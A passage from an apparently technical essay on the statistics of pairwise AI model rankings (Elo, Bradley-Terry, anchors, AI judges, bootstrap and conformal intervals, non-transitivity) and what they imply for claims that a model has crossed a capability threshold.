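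The measured rates are higher and vary less, ranging from 45.5% for o3 to 61.1% for the smaller o3 Mini. One reason is that the five-step scale counts a narrow loss and a clear loss as different verdicts. If the judge had recorded only whether each model beat the anchor, those 500 items could not have distinguished between any two of o3's rivals.

| Anchor (judge: DeepSeek-V3) | Informative items | Tau with the all-pairs ranking | Tau with human votes |
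|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (the strongest model) | 45.5% | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| o3 Mini | 61.1% | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 59.0% | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.8% | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (a weak model) | 50.9% | 0.827 | 0.448 |

Across all 22 anchors, the informative rate accounts for about 59% of the variation in how well an anchor reproduces the full ranking. The rate is therefore useful for choosing an anchor but not sufficient on its own, since Gemma 3 27B gave the best ranking with only an average rate.

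Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many items a benchmark needs to show that one model is better than another. They used a sign test, which counts how often each model gets the better verdict against the anchor and ignores items where the two verdicts are the same. The figures below assume a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Better model's share of informative items | Informative items needed | All items, if 61% are informative | All items, if 45% are informative |
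|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

These percentages can be converted to Elo points if each verdict is either a win or a loss. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that A beats the anchor and B loses to it, rather than the reverse, equal the odds that A would beat B directly, because the anchor's strength cancels out. A 55% share therefore corresponds to a gap of 35 points, and a 60% share to 70 points.

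With 750 items, Arena-Hard can reliably separate models 70 points apart, but not models 35 points apart, even with the best anchor. For comparison, the best American and Chinese models on Arena's leaderboard were 39 points apart in March 2026. A test that also uses how strongly each verdict favors a model needs somewhat fewer items. In a simulation where 54% of items were informative, it needed 930 items to detect the smallest difference, while the sign test needed 1,143.

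If a developer cares about only two models, using an anchor takes more verdicts than comparing them directly. Suppose one model is known to be exactly at a threshold and the target is 35 points stronger. If the judge compares them directly and always names a winner, 617 verdicts are enough. With the best anchor, the judge has to compare each model with the anchor on 1,012 items, which takes 2,024 verdicts.

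Adding items doesn't necessarily make up for a bad anchor. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied the number of items from 50 to 750, the average anchor's agreement with human rankings reached that of the full tournament at about 600 items. With o3 as the anchor, agreement stayed far lower throughout. This may be partly because so few of the extra items are informative, but it could also mean that a model's results against o3 depend on something other than its overall strength.

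### Agreement with human voters

Even a good anchor can only reproduce the ranking that the AI judge would have given after comparing all the pairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their rankings with the models' September 2025 scores on Chatbot Arena and found modest agreement. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the full tournament's ranking had a tau of 0.495 with the human ranking, which means the two ordered about a quarter of the model pairs differently.

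In the paper's list of results for each anchor, this figure ranged from 0.324 with o3 to 0.581 with Qwen3 32B. The paper's summary of the five judges gives a narrower range for DeepSeek-V3, from 0.371 to 0.562. On the detailed lists, the best and worst anchors differed by 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the judge. The best and worst judges, each using all the pairs, differed by 0.18. The choice of anchor therefore deserves about as much care as the choice of judge, although benchmark designers usually give it much less.

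An anchor that is good by one standard can be poor by the other. Qwen3 235B was among the worst anchors for reproducing DeepSeek-V3's own full ranking (0.844) but among the best for matching human voters (0.571). Neither ranking measures a dangerous capability, so the study shows how an anchor affects a ranking's precision, not whether the ranking measures the capability of interest.

### The Language Model Council's change of reference

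Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Council*, ran into the same problem two years earlier. They asked 20 models to give advice on 100 personal dilemmas and to judge each other's advice. To reduce the number of comparisons, they planned to compare every model's answer only with that of one reference model. They first chose GPT-4-0613 and tried it on 5% of the data.

When GPT-4-0613 was the reference opponent, the other models beat it very often, and the ratings of the best ones were hard to tell apart, even though its Chatbot Arena rating was high, at 1246. Zhao and colleagues believe that its answers were too short, averaging 173 words when the prompt suggested a limit of 250. They replaced GPT-4-0613 with Qwen-1.5-32B, which had finished in the middle of the trial run and had a Chatbot Arena rating of only 1126. The separation between models improved substantially.

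In the final results, GPT-4-0613 finished 18th of 20, with a predicted win rate of 26.9% against Qwen-1.5-32B, or about 174 rating points below it. The two best models had win rates of 65.6% and 59.2% against Qwen-1.5-32B. By the Bradley-Terry formula, their win rates against GPT-4-0613 would have been about 84% and 80%, narrowing the gap between them from 6.4 percentage points to about 4.

A reference of the right strength can still favour some models over others, and the new one may have done so. Qwen-1.5-110B, a larger model from the same family as the reference, finished first, ahead of GPT-4o, although it ranked only 20th on Chatbot Arena at the time. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model may have an unfair advantage when its opponent is always a smaller version of itself.

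A reference's reputation for general ability is a poor guide to its strength on a particular task. If a threshold concerns biology or hacking, the developer has to measure the reference on that subject. A short trial run may be enough to catch a bad choice. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that informative rates estimated from 10 items and three or more models correlated at 0.86 or higher with the rates on the full benchmark. The estimates also consistently placed the strongest and weakest models among the three least informative references.

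### References near the threshold

A mid-ranked anchor works well for ranking a whole pool because most models are rated fairly close to it. A threshold claim is only about whether one model is above or below the threshold. The middle of the pool has no special importance for such a claim, and a new frontier model may be rated hundreds of points away from it.

Suppose the developer sets a threshold of 1500 and the target's true rating is 1560. Against a reference rated 1500, the target wins 58.5% of comparisons, while a model exactly at the threshold wins 50%. Against a reference rated 1100, the target wins 93.4% and the model at the threshold wins 90.9%. By the same standard as in the power calculation, the developer needs about 210 comparisons with the 1500-rated reference to show that the target is above the threshold, and about 760 with the 1100-rated one.

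If the target is far from the threshold, a reference at 1500 gives only a rough estimate of its rating. This does little harm because the decision is then easy. A target 400 points above the threshold will win about 91% of its comparisons against references at the threshold, and the developer doesn't need to know whether the lead is 400 points or 500. Precision matters when the target is close to the threshold, and references near the threshold are then also near the target.

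Designers of pass/fail examinations reached a similar conclusion. The simplest model of such tests uses the same logistic function for the chance of a right answer, with the test-taker's ability in place of the target's rating and the question's difficulty in place of the opponent's rating. *A Comparison of Three Statistical Testing Procedures for Computerized Classification Testing* (Haring, 2014) describes procedures that choose questions to give the most information around the passing score. Suen (2022) used simulations to compare this approach with choosing the questions that are most informative at the test-taker's estimated ability.

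The limitations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues list also support this advice. They define mediocrity relative to the models in the pool, and they found that an anchor works best when its ability is similar to that of the models being ranked. If a benchmark is meant to rank strong models, the best anchor "must shift upwards to match them".

This seems to conflict with the need for a fixed anchor. For ranking, it does, because models keep improving and each change of anchor can disturb the scale. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark in the Lao language, reports that switching to a different baseline model changed the win rates but left the ranking largely stable. That is enough for a leaderboard, but if a developer had set the threshold at a 70% win rate against the baseline, a model could have crossed it only because the baseline changed.

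The conflict mostly disappears for a threshold claim. The threshold is supposed to stay fixed, so a frozen reference near it remains suitable however strong the newest models become. Finding such a reference is the harder problem. If no existing model has reached the threshold, every available reference may be well below it, and the developer has to extrapolate from lopsided results. Choosing a reference near the threshold also assumes that someone already knows where the threshold is on the scale.

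### Close comparisons and unreliable judges

One objection to relying on evenly matched opponents is that AI judges are least consistent when two texts are close in quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, asked six AI models to judge pairs of school texts and student essays that people had already rated. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict whichever text came first for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in quality, but only 66% of the closest pairs. The other 34% would normally count as ties.

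Ties of this kind pull every win rate towards 50%. If 34% of comparisons become ties and the rest keep the same proportions, a true lead of 60 points appears as a lead of about 39. The target still ranks above the reference, but the developer needs more comparisons to show it.

The effect may be smaller when the competitors are models. Two models can have equal ratings even if one writes clearly better answers to half of the items and clearly worse answers to the other half. Brocai and Becker also warn that their results, which come from educational texts, may not apply to leaderboards.

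Brocai and Becker mainly argue that mistakes on distant pairs harm a ranking much more than mistakes on close pairs, which do little harm. They simulated judges that each agreed with the human verdict on exactly 60% of comparisons but erred on different pairs. The judges that erred mostly on distant pairs produced much worse rankings. Among the real judges, consistency on distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of the final ranking. For close pairs the correlation was 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with only 12 combinations of judge and text collection.

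This is consistent with the rule that close comparisons carry the most information, because both follow from the same formula. Reversing a verdict changes the log-probability of the results by |d|, the gap between the two competitors in log-odds. The change is zero for equals and 4.6 for a gap of 800 points. A win by a much stronger model hardly moves the fitted ratings, which already made that result likely, but a mistaken verdict for the much weaker model moves them a lot.

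Distant references are therefore less informative and more vulnerable to the judge's mistakes. If the judge names the wrong winner in 5% of comparisons, whichever models are compared, the target rated 1560 wins 57.7% of comparisons against the reference at 1500 instead of 58.5%, and appears to be rated 1554. Against the reference at 1100, it wins 89.0% instead of 93.4%, and appears to be rated 1464. The first developer would correctly place the model above the threshold of 1500, while the second would place it below. More comparisons would make the second developer more confident in the wrong answer.

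Opponents rated far from the target are still useful for checking the judge. If a reference 800 points weaker than the target wins 5% of their comparisons instead of the expected 1%, either the judge is making mistakes or the two models' ratings do not accurately predict their head-to-head results.

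## How many comparisons and how many opponents are needed

A well-chosen reference makes each comparison informative, but the developer must still decide how many comparisons to run and how many opponents to use. The number of comparisons needed is easy to calculate if the references' ratings are exactly right and the comparison results are independent. Both assumptions usually fail, and then the number of opponents can matter more than the number of comparisons.

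### The standard error of a rating

Since the information p(1 − p) from separate comparisons adds up, the standard error of the target's rating in Elo points is

standard error = 173.7 / √(sum of p(1 − p))

The constant 173.7 converts natural-log units into points. The sum runs over all comparisons, so p, the target's chance of winning, can differ between opponents. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rating.

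| Comparisons with equal opponents | Standard error in points | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69 | ±136 |
| 100 | 35 | ±68 |
| 400 | 17 | ±34 |
| 1,000 | 11 | ±22 |
| 4,600 | 5 | ±10 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons. If the opponents are all 400 points weaker than the target, 100 comparisons give a margin of about ±118 points, and reducing it to ±10 takes about 14,000. A mix of opponents gives a margin in between. If the developer runs 100 comparisons against each of three opponents, one equal to the target, one rated 200 points lower and one rated 400 points lower, the margin is ±47 points, compared with ±39 for 300 comparisons against equals. The formula is an approximation that works only with a fair number of both wins and losses, so it doesn't apply to a record like 20 wins out of 20.

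If the target's true rating is 1560 and the threshold is 1500, about 130 comparisons with references rated 1500 bring the 95% margin of error down to 60 points. But the estimate will be below 1560 about half the time, and the interval will then include the threshold. For an 80% chance that the whole interval lies above 1500, the developer needs about 270 comparisons, more than the 210 that a one-sided test requires.

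### Errors in the references' own ratings

Each reference's rating is an estimate with a standard error. If a developer rates the target against only one reference, any error in that reference's rating carries over in full to the target's. For example, if the leaderboard rates the reference 20 points too high, that error raises the target's rating by 20 points.

The variances of independent errors add, so if the standard error is 20 points for the anchor's rating and 5 for the comparisons, the target's standard error is √(20² + 5²), or about 21 points. With 4,600 comparisons, the target's margin of error is about ±40 points, instead of the ±10 it would be if the anchor's rating were exact.

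Four references with independent errors of 20 points each would together contribute only 10 points of error, because their errors partly cancel. But if only ten comparisons link the references to the model that fixes the scale, that link has a standard error of 110 points, and its error doesn't cancel because it shifts every reference by the same amount.

The anchor's error disappears if the developer states the threshold as a distance from that anchor, such as "100 points above B", because the comparisons measure this distance directly. Otherwise, the total error must include it. Kargi and Salinas rate a new model by first fitting the ratings of all the other models, then holding those ratings fixed while they fit the new one's. This keeps the new model from shifting the scale, but resampling only its comparisons cannot reveal errors in the fixed ratings.

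### Comparisons, items and opponents

A developer can reach 4,000 comparisons by testing the target on 4,000 items against one opponent, or on 100 items against 40 opponents. The formula gives the same standard error for both designs, although the first is more sensitive to the choice of opponent and the second to the choice of items.

Some of the error comes from chance in the verdicts, because the same model may write a better or worse answer on another run and a voter may choose differently on another day. The items can also happen to suit the target, as when a test contains more programming than usual and the target is good at programming. The target may also do better against these particular opponents than its overall strength would predict, which is a matchup effect. More comparisons average out the chance in the verdicts, but they reduce the other two errors only if they include new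 items and new opponents.

A rough formula for the total is

(standard error)² = 173.7² / (sum of p(1 − p)) + a²/I + b²/J

where I is the number of items and J the number of opponents. The number a is the spread (standard deviation) of the target's advantage from item to item, and b is the spread of its matchup effects. If a is 100 points, 100 items leave an error of 10 points, however many opponents the target meets on them.

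To see how much the number of opponents matters, suppose b is 50 points, so the target's true lead over any one opponent typically differs by 50 points from the lead their ratings imply. Suppose also that these differences are independent and average zero across all the opponents the developer might have chosen. Ignoring item effects and the references' errors, the target's standard error is as follows.

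| Equal opponents | 400 comparisons in total | 4,000 in total | 40,000 in total | Lowest possible, 50/√J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 30 | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| 25 | 20 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

With four opponents, 4,000 comparisons still leave an error of about 26 points, and another 36,000 reduce it by less than one point. Spreading only 400 comparisons over 25 opponents, 16 for each, lowers the error to 20 points.

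A standard error of 26 points gives a 95% margin of about ±50, so a target measured at 1560 would narrowly clear a threshold of 1500. But this assumes that the developer knows the spread of the matchup effects. If the developer has to estimate it from the same four opponents, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 3.18, which widens the margin to about ±80 points, and the target no longer clears the threshold. With only one opponent, the developer cannot estimate the spread at all.

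The opponents also have to differ from each other. Ten versions of one company's model may share whatever makes the target do well against them. If the matchup effects of every pair of opponents have a correlation of 0.5, the error stays above 35 points no matter how many opponents the developer adds.

A threshold claim needs an allowance for matchup effects because it treats the rating as a measure of general strength, so the four opponents stand in for many that the target has never met. The allowance would be unnecessary if the claim were only that the target beats these four models. Whether real models have matchup effects as large as 50 points has to be measured and can't be determined from this arithmetic.

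### Bootstrap intervals

Most leaderboards estimate the error in their ratings with a bootstrap, which imitates collecting the data again many times. The operators draw n votes at random with replacement from the n recorded votes, so some votes appear several times and others not at all. They refit the ratings to the new set and repeat the process, often 1,000 times. A model's 95% interval is the range containing the middle 95% of its ratings.

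If the operators bootstrap by resampling individual votes, every resample contains the same opponents and almost the same items, so the interval leaves out most of the error that comes from the choice of opponents and items. In the example with four opponents and 4,000 comparisons, this bootstrap would give a standard error of about 5.5 points and an interval of ±11, but the real standard error is about 26. Intervals that narrow would contain the target's true rating only about a third of the time.

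The remedy is to resample whole items, each with all its votes, or whole opponents. Resampling opponents works poorly when there are few of them. With four, the estimated error is about 13% too small, and with a single anchor the opponents' contribution is estimated as zero, because every resample contains the same anchor.

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains how to choose a method for drawing problems from benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which uses programming problems from real software projects. If the problems are independent, drawing from the whole set is enough. If a new version of the benchmark would keep the same mix of projects, the method should draw within each project. If problems from one project tend to be easy or hard for a model together, the method has to treat each project as a block. When all these methods give similar answers, assuming independence does little harm.

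The choice of what to resample when computing intervals matters much more for some benchmarks than for others. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), four models each proposed a research idea based on the same literature, which gave six pairs of proposals for each of 200 sets of papers. Resampling whole sets of papers instead of single pairs widened the models' intervals by 11% to 27%. For GLM-5, the most affected model, the 1,200 pairs provided only about as much information as 740 independent pairs. The order of the four models was the same in all 10,000 resamples, so the narrower intervals would not have misled anyone who only wanted the ranking.

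The effect was much larger in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of coding tests without pairwise comparisons. Each model attempted every problem five times, and results on the same problem had a typical correlation of 0.744. Five attempts at one problem therefore gave about as much information about performance on new problems as 1.3 attempts at separate problems. For claims about new problems, intervals that accounted for this correlation were about twice as wide as intervals that treated every attempt as independent, and 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard became indistinguishable. For claims about only the tested problems, the intervals that assumed independence were about twice as wide as necessary.

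*Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) compares models pairwise and resamples prompts to estimate its confidence intervals. Each of its 167 competitors plays at least 400 matches, and the 95% margins for the models it compares are about ±30 to ±39 points. The formula gives ±34 points for 400 comparisons against equally strong opponents. A group of 23 models also met each other on every prompt, but extra matches on the same prompts narrow these intervals less than matches on new prompts would.

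### Voters and games as samples

Votes from the same person can also resemble each other. Operators could account for this by resampling voters, but outsiders cannot do so for Arena because its published data do not identify voters. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that one person may have cast several of the votes.

*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected over 6,000 votes on AI-generated research ideas from 105 computer scientists, or roughly 57 votes per person. Rankings based on a random half of the voters had an average correlation of 0.980 with the full ranking over 200 trials. The average was 0.998 when one field of computer science was left out at a time. This is good evidence for the ranking but weaker evidence for a threshold claim, because a model's rating can move by 30 points without changing its rank.

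In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark where models write programs that play games against each other, the choice of games matters far more than the number of matches. Eight models played 10 tournaments per pair in each of six games, with 15 rounds per tournament. The rounds are not independent, because the models keep working on the same code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall, but less than a third of those that followed a loss.

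Yang and colleagues therefore calculate ratings from tournaments rather than rounds. Each model played 420 tournaments, for which the formula gives a margin of about ±33 points against equal opponents. Treating each model's 6,300 rounds as independent would have given ±9. In their bootstrap checks, more than 98% of model pairs kept the same order.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished first across CodeClash's six games, 29 points ahead of GPT-5. But it was 442 points ahead in Core War, where programs try to disable each other in a simulated computer's memory, and 351 points behind in poker. If the six games were a random sample of the games CodeClash might have used, the standard error of the average lead would be about 110 points. A different six games could easily have put GPT-5 first, and that would still be true after thousands more tournaments in the original six.

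### Match order in running Elo ratings

Early leaderboards had another source of error because they used the running Elo update, whose result depends on the order of the games. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 games between two models and shuffled the results into as many as 10,000 orders, starting both models at 1400 each time. When one model won 60% of the games, the ratings were stable. When the win rate was close to 50%, the order of the games often determined which model finished ahead, especially with a large step size K.

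However many games two nearly equal models play, the gap between their running ratings keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about √(173.7 × K) points. This is about 26 points for K = 4, the value that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for Chatbot Arena, and about 53 points for K = 16. A model that wins 55% of its games against another has a true lead of 35 points, but with K = 16 it would finish behind in about a quarter of all possible orders of the games.

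Boubdir and colleagues found the same pattern in human votes on 400 prompts. Flan-T5-XXL, which beat its smaller sibling 64% to 36%, stayed ahead in every setting. The ranking of two Dolly versions, which split their comparisons 51% to 49%, was much less stable. The researchers recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 orders of the comparisons, though a Bradley-Terry fit makes this unnecessary.

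Averaging over orders cannot compensate for too few votes. On 400 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is at least 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 51% to 49% is compatible with either Dolly model being better. Reliably detecting a true win rate of 51% would take about 15,000 comparisons.

The standard errors of ratings averaged over many match orders can also be misleading. In one of the simulations, model A beat B 51% of the time and B beat C 75% of the time. With a step size of K = 1 and 100 orders, the average ratings were 1434 for A and 1454 for B, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.6, so B was 20 points ahead although A was the better model. The standard errors measured only the variation between orders, but the ranking was wrong because K was too small for the ratings to settle. With K = 16, A was ahead by 7 points on average, which is the correct gap for a 51% win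 rate.

### Leads that depend on a few votes

A bootstrap shows how much a rating would vary between random samples. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked instead how few votes someone would have to remove to change which model ranks first. Trying every set of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to check that the order had changed. Refitting confirms any change the method finds, but the method may miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the order.

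| Data | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena (website design), human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the Chatbot Arena data, two versions of GPT-4 held the first two places. Both decisive votes were losses by one of these versions to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have the most influence for the same reason that a judge's mistakes do the most harm when the two models are far apart in strength.

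Even so, two votes can't move a rating far. If a model has 4,000 comparisons with an average information of 0.2, removing one of these upsets raises its rating by about 0.2 points. If two votes were enough to change the order, the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, and a reader would have been wrong to treat either as the better model. The small percentage is therefore alarming mainly to people who care which model ranks first.

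A threshold claim is much harder to overturn when the target leads by a reasonable margin. If a target wins 585 of 1,000 comparisons against a reference at the threshold, it leads by 60 points, and someone would have to remove 170 of its wins to eliminate that lead. But a lead that is only just statistically significant depends on a smaller share of the comparisons as the sample grows. In n comparisons between two models, the leader has about 1.96√n more wins than losses. Eliminating that lead requires removing wins that make up 20% of the comparisons when n is 100, 2% when n is 10,000 and 0.2% when n is a million.

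Huang and colleagues similarly distinguish chance from the worst case. The same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials when they removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, and in 97 of 100 when they removed 0.1%. In every other dataset, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials with 1% removed.

Arena's published ranks partly allow for sampling error. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above its own, so several models can share first place. Removing 29 votes still changed which models shared it. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also includes only six models, and a benchmark with few models is less likely to have two nearly tied at the top.

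The method is most useful to a developer as an audit. If removing a handful of votes would move the target across the threshold, someone can read those votes and check whether they are sensible. The audit matters more when people may be manipulating the ranking, because the votes may then not be a fair sample. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Min and colleagues (2025) in which adding a few hundred false votes to 1.7 million real ones changed the top of the ranking considerably.

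### Conformal intervals

Resampling cannot reveal an error that is the same in every resample. If an AI judge consistently exaggerates the difference between strong and weak models, every set of ratings fitted to its verdicts will exaggerate it too. To account for this, Kargi and Salinas compare the judge's ratings with human ratings for models that have both. The errors show how wide the interval for a new model should be.

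The study used human votes on 55 models from Chatbot Arena and about 25,000 comparisons for each of eight AI judges, which gave each model roughly 900 appearances per judge. It rated each model in turn from the AI verdicts and compared the result with the rating from human votes. With ordinary verdicts of win, tie or loss, the AI ratings were off by 46 points on average. The judges ordered the models well, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98, but they rated strong models too high and weak models too low.

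Much of this error came from treating a narrow win like a clear one. Kargi and Salinas therefore replaced each verdict with a probability, σ(βs), where s is the difference between the two answers' grades. They chose β to match human votes on comparisons between other models only. The average error fell to 18 points.

To construct the intervals, they randomly assigned 27 models to calibration and 28 to testing, and repeated this five times. The procedure, known as split conformal prediction, has these steps:

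1. For each calibration model, divide the size of the error in its AI rating by its bootstrap standard error.
2. Sort the 27 ratios and take the 26th smallest, q.
3. Give each new model an interval of its AI rating plus or minus q times its own bootstrap standard error.

If the new model resembles the calibration models, its ratio is equally likely to have any rank among the 28. The chance that it is no larger than q is therefore 26 in 28, or 93%, which is above the 90% target. The argument doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or the judge to be unbiased.

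| | Win, tie or loss | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in points | 45.9 | 17.9 |
| Median width of the 90% intervals, range over eight judges | 132–261 | 74–143 |
| Human ratings inside the interval, range over eight judges | 88.6–97.9% | 92.1–96.4% |

With equally rated opponents, 900 independent comparisons would give a 90% interval about 38 points wide. The intervals from ordinary verdicts are roughly three to seven times as wide, and most of the extra width comes from error that a larger sample would not remove. Even the better method leaves margins of about ±37 to ±72 points, so whether a target with an AI rating of 1560 clears a threshold of 1500 depends on the judge.

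The guarantee depends on the new model and its prompts being similar to those used for calibration. When Kargi and Salinas applied the original value of q to a newer set of Arena data, only 71% of the human ratings fell inside intervals meant to contain 90% of them. On a set of French votes, 82% did. Recalculating q from human ratings in the new data raised coverage to 94% and 95%, respectively, but a developer can do this only after people have voted on enough of the new models.

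Results were more encouraging when Kargi and Salinas calibrated the method on models that had appeared by one of three dates in May 2025 and tested it on models that appeared later. The intervals based on probabilities contained 93% of the later models' human ratings, compared with 78% for those based on ordinary verdicts.

These percentages are averages over models of all strengths, so the method could reach 90% overall and still fail for most of the strongest models, which are usually the ones a threshold claim concerns. Higher confidence also requires more calibration models. A 90% interval needs at least 9, a 95% interval at least 19 and a 99% interval at least 99. Kargi and Salinas had 55 models in total, too few for a 99% interval.

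## When one number cannot describe a model's strength

The third premise of a threshold claim is that the target model's results reflect its overall strength and not the particular opponents it met. If this is false, a developer can measure the target's rating very precisely against one set of reference models and get a clearly different rating against another.

### Transitivity and additivity

Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons and B beats C in 70%. How often A should beat C depends on how regular we assume the results are.

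| Condition | A's win rate against C |
|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | more than 50% |
| Strong transitivity | at least 70% |
| Additivity (the Bradley-Terry model) | 84% |

Weak transitivity rules out only cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), strong transitivity holds in every random utility model, which gives each option one value and adds random noise. The Bradley-Terry model also requires rating leads to add up, so two leads of 147 points, each worth a 70% win rate, make a 294-point lead, worth an 84% win rate.

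Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, prove that one set of ratings can reproduce every win rate exactly if and only if, for every three models,

log(pAB/pBA) + log(pBC/pCB) + log(pCA/pAC) = 0

where pAB is the chance that A beats B.

Results can be transitive and still break this rule. Suppose a threshold is set at the rating of a strong reference, S. Both S and the target beat a weak reference, W, 90% of the time, perhaps because the judge picks the wrong winner in the remaining cases. S beats the target 60% of the time. These results satisfy strong transitivity, with S first, the target second and W last. But a developer who tests the target only against W will rate it equal to S and conclude it has reached the threshold, while one who tests it only against S will rate it 70 points below the threshold.

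Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, prove that Elo ratings misrepresent some simple transitive games. They argue that real games tend to be transitive but not additive, so the absence of cycles doesn't establish the third premise.

### A cycle and a copy

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, each model wins half of its comparisons, so the fit gives all three the same rating. It predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, which is wrong by 20 percentage points.

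Suppose someone then adds an exact copy of B, and every pair again plays equally often. A now usually beats two of its opponents and usually loses to one, so its overall win rate rises from 50% to 56.7%. C's falls to 43.3%. The Bradley-Terry fit chooses ratings that make each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins, so A's rating rises by about 35 points and C's falls by about 35.

| Model | No copies | One copy of B | Nine copies of B |
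|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1535 | 1609 |
| B and its copies | 1500 | 1500 | 1500 |
| C | 1500 | 1465 | 1391 |

With one copy, the ratings imply that A beats C 60% of the time, although C still wins 70% of their comparisons. If the threshold were 1530, A would have crossed it without any model changing. Anchoring B's rating keeps the scale's zero from shifting, but it wouldn't prevent this crossing because B's rating never moved.

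Copies have this effect only when additivity fails. If the win rates fitted the Bradley-Terry model, A's results against the copy would match its rating, and the copy would only make the ratings more precise. Real pools contain many near-copies because companies release several versions and sizes of the same model. A company could also deliberately raise its model's rating by entering more copies of an opponent that the model beats unusually often.

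### Two proposed remedies

Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among Go-playing programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to these three and five other programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three matchups.

Their first remedy is multidimensional Elo, which gives each model two or more extra numbers besides its strength θ. With two extra numbers, u and v, the chance that i beats j is

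σ(θi − θj + ui·vj − vi·uj)

The last two terms change sign when i and j swap places, so they can represent a cycle. For the 70% cycle, three equal strengths and suitable values of u and v reproduce all three win rates exactly. For the Go programs, this version picked the right favourite in all three matchups, and its win rates were within about 5 percentage points of the observed ones.

Multidimensional Elo predicts results better, but a threshold on θ alone ignores what the other numbers describe about a model's strength. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that someone can still manipulate these ratings by adding copies.

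The second remedy, Nash averaging, is designed so that adding copies of a model doesn't change the scores. It uses a game in which two players each pick a mixture of models, and the payoff is the average log-odds that one player's mixture beats the other's. The method finds a mixture that no other mixture can beat on average, choosing the most even one if there are several. It then scores each model by its average log-odds against that mixture. In the cycle, A, B and C each make up a third of the mixture. When the copy of B is added, B and its copy make up a sixth each, and every model still scores zero.

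Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture depends on which models are in the data, that the evaluator loses control over how much each opponent counts, and that a small change in the results can change the mixture abruptly. When they applied the method to 20 players of 54 Atari games, it concentrated on games that were difficult for the programs, and a human player tied with the best of the programs. "Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory" objects that the method can judge competitors on only a few tasks even when results on many are available.

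Nash averaging avoids distortion from copies, but it does not provide the fixed scale that the first premise requires for thresholds. If one model beats all the others, the mixture consists of that model alone. That model scores zero, and every other model's score is its log-odds of beating the leader. When a stronger model joins, all the older models' scores change.

### Elo's predictions when its model is wrong

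How much this matters depends on how far real results depart from the rating model. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) examines eight datasets: chess, Go, Renju (a board game), tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Hearthstone and about 1.5 million Chatbot Arena comparisons among 129 AI models.

One test of the Bradley-Terry model split each of eight datasets at random into two halves. It used the first half to estimate two extra predictors for each game, then fitted the model to the second half with and without them. If the model is correct, the extra predictors shouldn't improve the fit by more than chance allows. They improved it significantly in all eight, so the test rejected the model every time.

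The evidence against the model was weakest for Chatbot Arena, with a p-value of 0.001, compared with less than one in ten billion for five of the other datasets. Tang and colleagues' first choice of predictors did not lead to rejection on Chatbot Arena or Hearthstone, and they then used predictors from a model that allows cycles. A separate test with running Elo ratings as the extra predictors decisively rejected the model on Chatbot Arena.

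Tang and colleagues next compared how well different methods predicted each game from the games before it. The table gives the average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a method assigned to the actual result. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.693.

| Dataset | Games per competitor | Elo | Multidimensional Elo | Separate win rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
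| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

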